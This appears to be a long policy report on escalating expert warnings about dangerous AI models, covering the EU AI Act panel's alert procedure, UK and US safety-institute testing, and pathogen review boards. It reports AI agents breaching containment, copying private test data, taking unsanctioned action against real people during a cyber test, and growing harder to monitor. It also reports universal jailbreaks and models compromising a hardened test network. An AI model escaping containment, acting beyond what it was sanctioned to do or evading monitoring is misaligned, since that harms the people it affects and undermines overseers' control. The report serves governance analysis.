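An alert fails if fewer than 31 members vote, even if they are unanimous, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 70% of those voting support an alert, which would be strong agreement on an uncertain scientific question, it passes only if at least about 45 members vote. The regulation does not lower the 31-vote requirement when members step aside because of a conflict of interest.

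An alert backed by 31 members is difficult to dismiss as one researcher's pet concern, and the need to persuade colleagues should prevent some false alarms. But requiring that many votes could block alerts that meet the "reason to suspect" standard. A member who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model is dangerous arguably has reason to suspect it, yet many scientists would hesitate to vote for a formal warning they believed was probably wrong.

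The voting requirement is hardest to meet for a danger that only specialists understand. The panel's expertise ranges from cyber offence to measuring compute. If ten members could properly judge a finding in virology, they would still need 21 votes from colleagues who had to trust their judgement on much of it.

The regulation leaves open what happens when members don't reply. It requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, a circulated proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, members who didn't reply would in effect support the alert instead of opposing it. One objection would normally be enough to force an ordinary vote.

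The regulation also requires the Commission to publish the rules of procedure, but its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention them. It is therefore unclear to the public whether silence can count towards the 31 votes. Even if the rules allow it, counting silence as support for an alert would be risky, because a provider could argue that members who never replied had not made the decision the regulation requires. Recorded votes would be safer, and the panel could hold them online to keep turnout high.

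The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and has some influence over these rules for voting on them. The panel adopts the rules by simple majority, but the secretariat must propose them and agree to them. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

### Asking a provider for information

Published material may not be enough to support an alert, so the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a provider. The panel cannot issue a binding demand itself. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page describes these requests to the Commission as a way to help the panel carry out its tasks, including alerts.

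At least one third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must authorise a rapporteur to make a request. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing the task and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Even if the office agrees, the regulation permits but does not require it to prepare a decision for the Commission to send to the provider.

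Members who start an alert on their own initiative may get stuck early on, because they need a rapporteur and cannot appoint one themselves. One article of the regulation gives the power to appoint one to the Commission, in consultation with the chair, and another refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. Neither article requires anyone to appoint a rapporteur for an alert that members start themselves. Officials could therefore delay a request by leaving the post empty, without having to refuse it and explain why.

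Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the information, and only for a limited time. Before they get access, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits could prevent most voters from examining the strongest evidence for an alert, which may be confidential test results. If a rapporteur and two contributors see the crucial documents, at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for the alert will not have seen them. The group could reasonably give its colleagues a summary, since all panel members sign a confidentiality declaration, but the regulation does not clearly permit this.

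Some secrecy makes sense because the documents might describe how to bypass a model's safeguards, and a leak from a panel of 60 would be hard to trace. A company might also give fuller answers if it expected three readers instead of 60. Letting every voting member read the documents in a secure room would be slower and more expensive, but members could then judge the evidence for themselves.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

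The panel sends its alert through a secure interface, which also lets it change or withdraw the alert. The AI Office must then decide whether to use its powers, which include requesting documents, evaluating the model and asking the provider to take measures. Before it uses any of them, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. If it uses none of them, it must close the alert.

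Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", which makes an investigation sound like the normal result. Article 90, which is binding, says only that the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert.

The office can also restart the two-week deadline by asking for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers, and a new two-week period begins. If the office asks on day 13 and the members need ten days to answer, the decision may not come until day 37. The regulation does not limit how often the office can do this. It also sets no consequence for a missed deadline, such as an automatic request for documents from the provider.

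The office can close an alert more quietly than it can refuse a request for information. When it refuses a request, it must give the panel its reasons, and it must regularly report to the Board on the requests it receives and its decisions. The regulation sets no such duties for closed alerts. The office must tell the Board about any measures it takes, but if it takes none, the member states might never learn that 31 scientists had warned about a model.

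Two weeks is still a reasonable period for an initial decision. The office only has to decide in that time whether to start looking into a model, not whether the model is dangerous, and requesting documents takes little work. But its resources are limited. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the Commission's full powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. An alert that required a difficult laboratory evaluation would compete with the rest of their work.

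If the office acts, the panel advises the Commission on the measures through a rapporteur and two contributors, whom the secretariat appoints in consultation with the chair. If the office closes the alert, the regulation gives the panel no right to appeal. Members can gather more evidence and seek 31 votes again, or raise the matter informally with the officials who run their secretariat. An informal warning would need no vote, but no deadline would apply to it.

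### The panel's first six months

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission received its full investigative powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. Applications for the panel closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel had no members to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

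The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) described a panel of 60 experts with experience in areas such as advanced AI, engineering and technical auditing. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Within two months of the panel's appointment, Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems, which gave the experts a major case to consider.

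On 9 October, 12 weeks after that announcement, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

After this meeting the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the office asked for details of every breach of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk summarises a report that the Commission also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting.

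In an earlier round, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by 7 September, according to MLex (2026), which called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work and invited members to suggest topics. Almost six months after their appointment, the members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

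The Commission's accounts of these meetings mention no qualified alert, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the panel had not issued one. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests. It does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation, and members may not disclose confidential information themselves. Officials would also have most reason to keep an alert secret if it concerned a serious unpatched flaw.

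If the panel has raised no alerts, it has not necessarily failed. The best-known incident of 2026 was already public, so an alert about it would have given the AI Office little new information. Alerts are mainly meant for cases in which scientists notice a dangerous model that officials have overlooked, and the panel has not yet faced one.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus changed the procedure

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley, the law took effect on 27 July and mainly extended deadlines for high-risk systems, added prohibited practices and simplified some rules.

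It appears to have left the alert procedure unchanged. The Commission's text of Article 52, which reflects the law as of 27 July, shows no amendments. An AI-generated list of changes in BILL's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* does not include Articles 51, 52, 68 or 90, but such a list may contain errors and is weaker evidence than the official text.

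According to the same list, the Omnibus did amend Article 69, which lets member states call on the panel's experts. The changes concern the fees states pay and how they consult the experts. The Omnibus also moved oversight of some AI systems to the AI Office, so the officials who would handle an alert have more to do.

### Models still in testing

The most important legal uncertainty is whether the panel can send an alert about an unreleased model. One obstacle is the research exemption in Article 2(8), although it does not cover real-world testing. Another is the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which, as IAPP points out, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release.

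On a literal reading, the panel therefore cannot send an alert about an unreleased model under Article 90, for two reasons. The Act does not apply to the research, and the model isn't a "general-purpose AI model".

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, rejects that result. He told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. This is a sensible reading of the purpose of Article 2(8), because an agent that attacks a real company is no longer confined to a test in any ordinary sense, even if its developer meant it to be. But the wording about real-world testing is part of the Article 2(8) exemption, so it doesn't directly answer the objection that an unreleased model falls outside the definition in Article 3(63).

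The Commission has suggested another argument, which would address both the research exemption and the exclusion. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use did count, both provisions would stop applying, since they cover only the period before release. But almost every developer uses its models internally while testing them. If ordinary testing counted as market placement, the research exemption would cover very little, so a court might be reluctant to read it that way.

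Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its position. He told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption really covered models that escape. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, considers the Act insufficient for the most advanced models, partly because he thinks the AI Office has too few ways to punish a company.

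Virkkunen is more confident, and said on the day of the panel's special meeting that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described the Act's coverage of models that escape testing as an open question. She may be right, but the Commission has said only that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market, which gives the panel little to rely on.

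The panel can sometimes avoid the problem by basing its alert on a released model with the same weakness. In the Hugging Face case, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also copied private test data, so the panel could have named that model and cited the unreleased one as supporting evidence. This would not work if a dangerous ability appeared only in a model that the company was still testing.

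## What can AI safety institutes do when their tests find a dangerous model?

An AI safety institute that finds a dangerous model can warn the developer, brief its own government and publish the result, but it cannot order anyone to act. Companies voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test leading models before release, sometimes with their safeguards switched off. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, has little access to models but has a legal route to an enforcement body.

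### Whom the institutes tell

AISI is a research organisation within a government department, and over two years it studied more than 30 leading AI systems. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI is also meant to help the companies strengthen their own systems, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A worrying result can therefore go to the developer, the government or both.

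When testers find a flaw in a model's safeguards, the developer is the obvious one to tell. For example, AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although they still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The developer usually wants to fix such a flaw, so the institute needs no legal power to make it listen.

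Institutes and developers find it harder to agree when the danger lies in the model's abilities. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak with a new filter, but it can't easily remove a model's skill at breaking into computers without also making the model worse at programming. To act on the finding, the developer might have to delay or restrict a product. If it considers the risk acceptable, the institute can only try to persuade it.

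The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies work closely with AISI, according to a UK government factsheet. These agencies can use AISI's findings to prepare defences, but the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. A minister who received an alarming briefing would probably have to ask the company to delay deployment.

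The UK's agreements with developers don't fill this gap. *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out the "shared intent" of the company and the UK's technology department to collaborate. Governments normally choose a memorandum when they don't want to create legally enforceable duties. AISI does not appear to have published a procedure specifying how serious a result must be before ministers hear of it, or how soon they must reply. Officials who work closely together may pass on a warning faster than they would under a formal procedure, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

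The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The government did not publish the full agreements.

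CyberScoop reports that US and UK government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques when the two companies gave them access to models. The companies announced this themselves in blog posts. CAISI cannot block a release, but the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. How a CAISI finding would reach the officials who hold that power is not public.

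Institutes also share their findings with each other. In May 2026 the UK and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information on advanced models' capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. Such agreements could matter a good deal for escalation, because the country whose testers discover a danger may have no authority over the developer. A UK institute's warning about an American model, for example, would have most effect if it reached someone in the US government who could act on it.

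### The network test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute's earlier simulations contained a weakness that the designers had planted for models to find. The new one, called Zero Energy, did not. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model could discover and exploit a route into a network whose security experts had already reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to build and secure. The results were:

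| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is a small sample. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions was probably above 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be slightly too high because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

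The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. Its software also lacked the latest security updates, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most real organisations rely on.

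These advantages make it hard to predict how the models would do against a real company with an alert security team. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the same network. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, so the models may be capable of more than the test showed.

In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since then a rapid advance in cyber capability. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected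 models to take much longer to solve the new network. A capability threshold based on this test would have needed replacing after its first use.

AISI also compared its results with OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. AISI concluded that its results supported the company's view that both models meet the threshold. The test is good evidence for the second condition, since the models were given a goal and worked out how to achieve it. It is weaker evidence for the first, which concerns real systems.

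AISI published its report too late to affect the model's launch, but the report could still help possible victims prepare. According to Constantin, AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model around 18 November, already rated Critical, and AISI published its results almost two weeks later. The most visible response came from the NCSC, which urged organisations to reassess their ability to withstand attacks.

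This was useful, but it was an easy case for the institute. The institute and the developer agreed, so nobody had to decide which was right. Both models were also almost certainly above every compute threshold, so the institute was not flagging a model that the rules had missed. The committee of MPs was more worried about what happens when an institute and a company disagree, because voluntary cooperation does not then guarantee any action. The Zero Energy test provides no evidence about how such a disagreement would end.

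### Testing by consent and by right

When a company consents to testing, an institute can get access and help that would be difficult to obtain by law. The company can provide a model before release, switch off its safeguards and have engineers explain odd results. Some companies now also give outside assessors access similar to an employee's. But relying on consent also lets the company decide which models the institute sees, when and for how long, and a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects an embarrassing result.

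Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and that its access to them has been under threat. They still consider the institute highly effective, and credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Both judgements can be correct, because an arrangement like this may produce excellent research for years and still fail when a company declines to take part.

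Institutes don't need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Trump administration had asked for this work in its AI Action Plan. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

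CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so readers might reasonably wonder whether it would judge an American company as strictly. The best protection against bias here is that other researchers can download the same model and repeat the test. They can't repeat a test of an unreleased model that a company has shown to one institute in confidence.

AISI has also used open-weight models to measure how quickly dangerous abilities spread. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's internal evaluations. AISI later found a narrower gap, even though the leading models' cyber abilities had advanced rapidly up to February 2026. It cautioned that this finding does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, an institute's test of a closed model gives defenders some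 warning of the abilities that anyone may soon be able to download.

Open-weight testing is well suited to models that fixed thresholds miss, because a researcher's worry is enough reason for an institute to test a small model. Its main weakness is that it starts only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

A legal right to test would let officials examine a closed model even if the developer objected. The EU's AI Office has this right under the AI Act, though it has far less experience testing models than AISI. A reluctant company could still supply the model with its safeguards on, answer questions slowly and provide no technical help. The law would have to specify in detail what the company must hand over, whereas a cooperative company often volunteers it.

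### Private and public warnings

A private warning gives the developer time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Software security researchers often tell a company about a vulnerability privately and agree to publish it after a set period, such as 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Without one, the company can ignore the warning while customers keep using the product, unaware of the problem.

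Waiting for a fix makes less sense when the finding concerns an ability rather than a flaw. No software update would have made GPT-6.2 Astra harmless while leaving its general programming skill intact, so network defenders most needed the information. AISI could tell them how often the models succeeded, at what cost and under what conditions. They did not need instructions for repeating the attack, and an institute can usually report the results without them.

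Publication also puts pressure on a developer in a way that a private warning does not, but the institute needs that developer's cooperation for its next test. It might therefore soften its wording or delay publication until after a launch, perhaps without anyone asking it to. There is no evidence that this happened with Zero Energy. The institute's conclusion there was blunt, but OpenAI had already given the model its highest risk rating.

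AISI also tends not to advise what should happen next. The UK government emphasised that the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report is not meant to make policy recommendations. This restraint helps the institute remain a trusted source of technical evidence. It also leaves ministers to decide what to do, and no rule requires them to reach a decision.

### Bodies that can only publish

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has even less formal power. According to its *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives and to inform international discussions. Its members first met in person in April 2026, and it released a preliminary report in July. That schedule is reasonable for surveying the evidence but much too slow for warning about a particular model. The panel's later brief on the Hugging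 Face breach shows it can respond to single events within months, but the companies had already made the breach public by then.

A body like this risks less than a testing institute does when it offends a developer, because its work doesn't depend on access to unreleased models. It can also reach governments that have no institute of their own. But it learns about most dangers from other people's reports, so it is better placed to explain a known problem than to discover a new one.

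Canada wants to create another international body, the Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea with other leaders, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, followed up with his foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). The talks included other members of the G7 group of large economies (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). By 3 December, Solomon wanted something in place very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises also asks them to support the board.

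The board doesn't exist yet, so its powers are an open question. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018 and which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. That body's recommendations are not legally binding, but they have some influence because members can use their national powers to carry them out. If an institute found a dangerous model, a technology board built the same way could pass the warning to a government able to act on it. The board would be much less useful if its members had no domestic powers over AI developers, which is roughly the UK's position today.

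### The argument over formal powers

The committee of MPs wants to change that. It argues mainly that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action on a disputed finding. It identifies the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop deployment as separate gaps. If a government filled only the first, AISI would be certain of seeing a model, but ministers would still have to persuade the developer to act on the results.

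Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He said that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. The committee accepts that those developers are largely outside the UK's jurisdiction, so the two sides mainly disagree about how the developers would react to such a law.

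The government has shown some interest in a narrower power. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a clause the government tabled in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is compatible with Reynolds's position, at least in principle, because a power to test some models is different from a duty to test them all. A discretionary power is also closer to what expert-triggered escalation needs, because officials could use it when a scientist raised a concern about a model that no threshold had caught.

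Formal powers could worsen the information an institute gets from companies, which is a stronger argument against them than the risk that companies will leave. At present, a company can show AISI a model without its safeguards and discuss the results frankly, because a bad result has no automatic consequences. If a bad result could block a launch, the company's lawyers would want to control what its engineers said. The company might also dispute the test's design or supply only what the law required.

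Some evidence suggests this danger is manageable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before release. A company that takes this position would struggle to justify leaving the UK over a duty to allow such tests. However, OpenAI also asks for harmonised rules, which is different from supporting a separate law in each country, and it can support evaluations without accepting a veto over its products. Reynolds's warning is therefore more convincing against a UK power to stop releases than against a right to test.

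An institute with a right to demand models would also have to handle them safely. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and told the public a week later. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring. It could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October. If the law had required a test before every launch, companies would have had to wait during that pause, or ministers would have had to waive the requirement.

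Parliament could give AISI's findings more weight without giving it any power over companies. For example, it could require ministers to reply within a fixed time whenever the institute formally told them a model was dangerous, and to explain their decision to a committee of MPs, in private if necessary. Foreign developers could not prevent this by keeping their products out of Britain. They might still become more guarded with the institute, but they would have less reason to than if its findings could directly stop a launch.

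## How do pathogen review boards catch research that lists miss?

A pathogen review board can catch research that a list misses, but only if someone recognises the danger and sends the project to the board. Under a framework that the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2017, funders referred only four projects for departmental review in about seven years. A July 2026 policy covers far more research, and scientists who fail to report dangerous work can now lose their federal funding.

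### Named agents and expected outcomes

Governments can decide which research needs extra review by listing dangerous microbes and toxins, or by describing results that would be dangerous whichever microbe the scientists started with.

The main US list belongs to the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) choose the human pathogens on it based on how harmful and contagious they are and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The list includes the Ebola virus and the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. Laboratories that hold a listed agent must generally register, write safety and security plans, and accept inspections. Like a compute threshold, the list is easy to apply, because a scientist can look up whether a microbe is on it.

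The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on the list when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the system. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains that listing it would have hampered the response to the pandemic. Clinics would have had to report every positive sample, and only registered laboratories could have done much of the work on treatments. The CDC can exempt people from these rules in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. So a very dangerous pathogen stayed off the list for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it was.

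In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned experiments that could enhance the virus that causes COVID-19. That November, the CDC added hybrids of that virus and the one behind the 2003 SARS outbreak to its list of regulated pathogens. This was close to an expert flag, since an informed person warned an authority without being obliged to, and the authority acted about seven months later. But the new entry covered only that combination, so the list did not cover a hybrid of two COVID-19 variants that researchers at Boston University reported in 2022.

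The 2017 framework covered research based on its expected outcome instead of a list of pathogens. It applied to research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. A scientist can apply a list just by knowing which microbes the lab has, but to apply the framework's definition, someone has to predict the result of an experiment before it is done.

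Separate rules on "dual use" research, which others could misuse to cause harm, combined the two approaches. They covered certain types of experiment, but only if the work involved any of 15 named agents and toxins.

Outcome categories can miss research too. GAO describes a grant to study coronaviruses in bats that fell outside the 2017 framework. According to officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, nobody had shown that these viruses could infect humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. They may have interpreted the framework correctly, but the case shows that a category can depend on evidence that is scarcest for new pathogens. A regulator who waited for proof that a new AI model could cause a catastrophe would face the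 same problem.

### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions of the virus that could spread between mammals. The board recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details that could help someone misuse them.

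The authors then presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. The board met again in late March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The majority concluded that Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought that new evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature made the findings more useful for spotting dangerous strains. The minority believed that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of it soon. Changing the advice was reasonable in principle because the board had new information. Publishing the vote was also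 useful because it let officials see that a third of the voting members still opposed publication.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, alleged in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to steer the board towards the reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). Osterholm directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. He also complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". The letter is one participant's account, and the majority gave scientific reasons for its vote.

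The board itself wrote that institutions should identify such concerns early in a project, not when a paper is ready for publication. By the time the board saw these papers, the viruses already existed, so it could advise only on what to publish.

Listing a dangerous microbe does not ensure that anyone examines what a scientist plans to do with it. H5N1 was on the list, the Select Agent Program was already overseeing both projects, and inspectors could check whether the laboratories were secure. But the board found no specific guidelines for deciding beforehand whether the benefits of such an experiment justified its risks.

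The government also had a conflict of interest, because HHS, the department that includes NIH, had paid for the research and was also responsible for responding to a warning about it. NIH had funded both studies and received the board's nonbinding advice, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The head of HHS made the final recommendation.

### How a project reached the board

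In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The 2017 framework then moved the main review to the period before a project received funding. Together with the dual-use rules, it produced the following route:

1. The scientist checked whether the proposed work involved one of the 15 listed agents and a type of experiment covered by the dual-use rules.
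2. A committee at the scientist's institution assessed the risks and, where necessary, prepared a plan to reduce them. A biosafety committee also reviewed most work with altered genetic material.
3. The funding agency arranged a scientific review of the proposal. If it was considering funding the project, its staff also had to decide whether the work might involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen.
4. If they thought so, they referred it to a group of HHS officials from several disciplines, who weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation.

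The agency then made the final decision and could reject the recommendation. It had to report its decision to the review group and the White House science office.

In the early stages of these four checks, the scientist and the institution worked mainly from the list of 15 agents, while the framework made the funder responsible for spotting enhanced pandemic pathogens. NSABB (2023) found that the policy did not give scientists and institutions an adequate role in identifying this research, although they knew the work best. It also warned that the policy could overlook some research that created or used dangerous enhanced pathogens.

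The funder had to interpret "reasonably anticipated" without a definition. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation, while NIH officials considered the criteria clear. Yet the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, had written its own guidance instructing staff to err on the side of including a project.

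Suppose an agency's scientists estimate a 20% chance that an experiment will produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Under the "more likely than not" reading, they need not refer it, although few people would accept that risk without a second opinion. Referral should usually require much less certainty than stopping the work, because a referral only brings more people to look at it.

### Four referrals

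ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page by the HHS office that coordinates the departmental reviews, lists every project that the group considered under the 2017 framework:

| Referred | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Affected by the 2014 pause | Funded with added conditions |
| 2018 | Affected by the 2014 pause | Funded with added conditions |
| 2019 | New referral | Funded without the enhancement work |
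| 2024 | New referral | Not funded |

The government had already learned of the two 2018 projects during the pause, so the framework's screening produced only two new cases. For comparison, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the dual-use rules.

These figures don't give a rate of misses. Most work on a dangerous microbe does not make it more dangerous, and some scientists may have dropped risky experiments to avoid a review. NIAID also let applicants remove or change the work in question instead of sending it to the department, so four might be close to the right number. But outsiders have no good way to tell without an independent check of a sample of the projects that agencies did not refer.

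Even the few known cases are hard for outsiders to assess. GAO reported in 2023 that the review group found the 2019 project acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. But according to ASPR, the group found the enhancement work unacceptable as proposed. The department does not publish proposals for work it did not fund, so the public cannot check which account is more accurate.

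GAO compared the framework with five features of good oversight: the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency, independence and the authority to enforce decisions. It found shortcomings in the ability to carry out reviews, because the referral standard was vague, and in transparency, because HHS did not publish the review group's membership or explain how it applied its criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in this kind of research. GAO replied that HHS could describe the members' expertise without naming them. By December 2025, nearly three years later, HHS had not carried out GAO's recommendations for fixing these shortcomings.

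GAO did not list a lack of independence among the shortcomings, partly because NIAID had created a committee to check its staff's findings. But the framework left each referral to an agency that was already considering funding the project. Officials who think a proposal is scientifically excellent may sincerely underestimate its risks, and a referral could delay the project. All four referrals came from NIAID, so the department depended heavily on the judgement of the institute with the most at stake in the research.

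The review seems to have been worthwhile, since in both of the new cases the funder abandoned the enhancement work after the department examined it. The weakness was in referral, because the group could review only what an agency sent. Members of the EU's AI panel have an advantage because they can begin an alert without a referral, but they still need someone to tell them about dangers that only a developer can see.

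### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, Boston University researchers posted a paper about their hybrid of two COVID-19 variants. The hybrid was deadlier to mice than Omicron but less deadly than the original strain, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022), so critics and defenders could each choose a comparison that supported their case.

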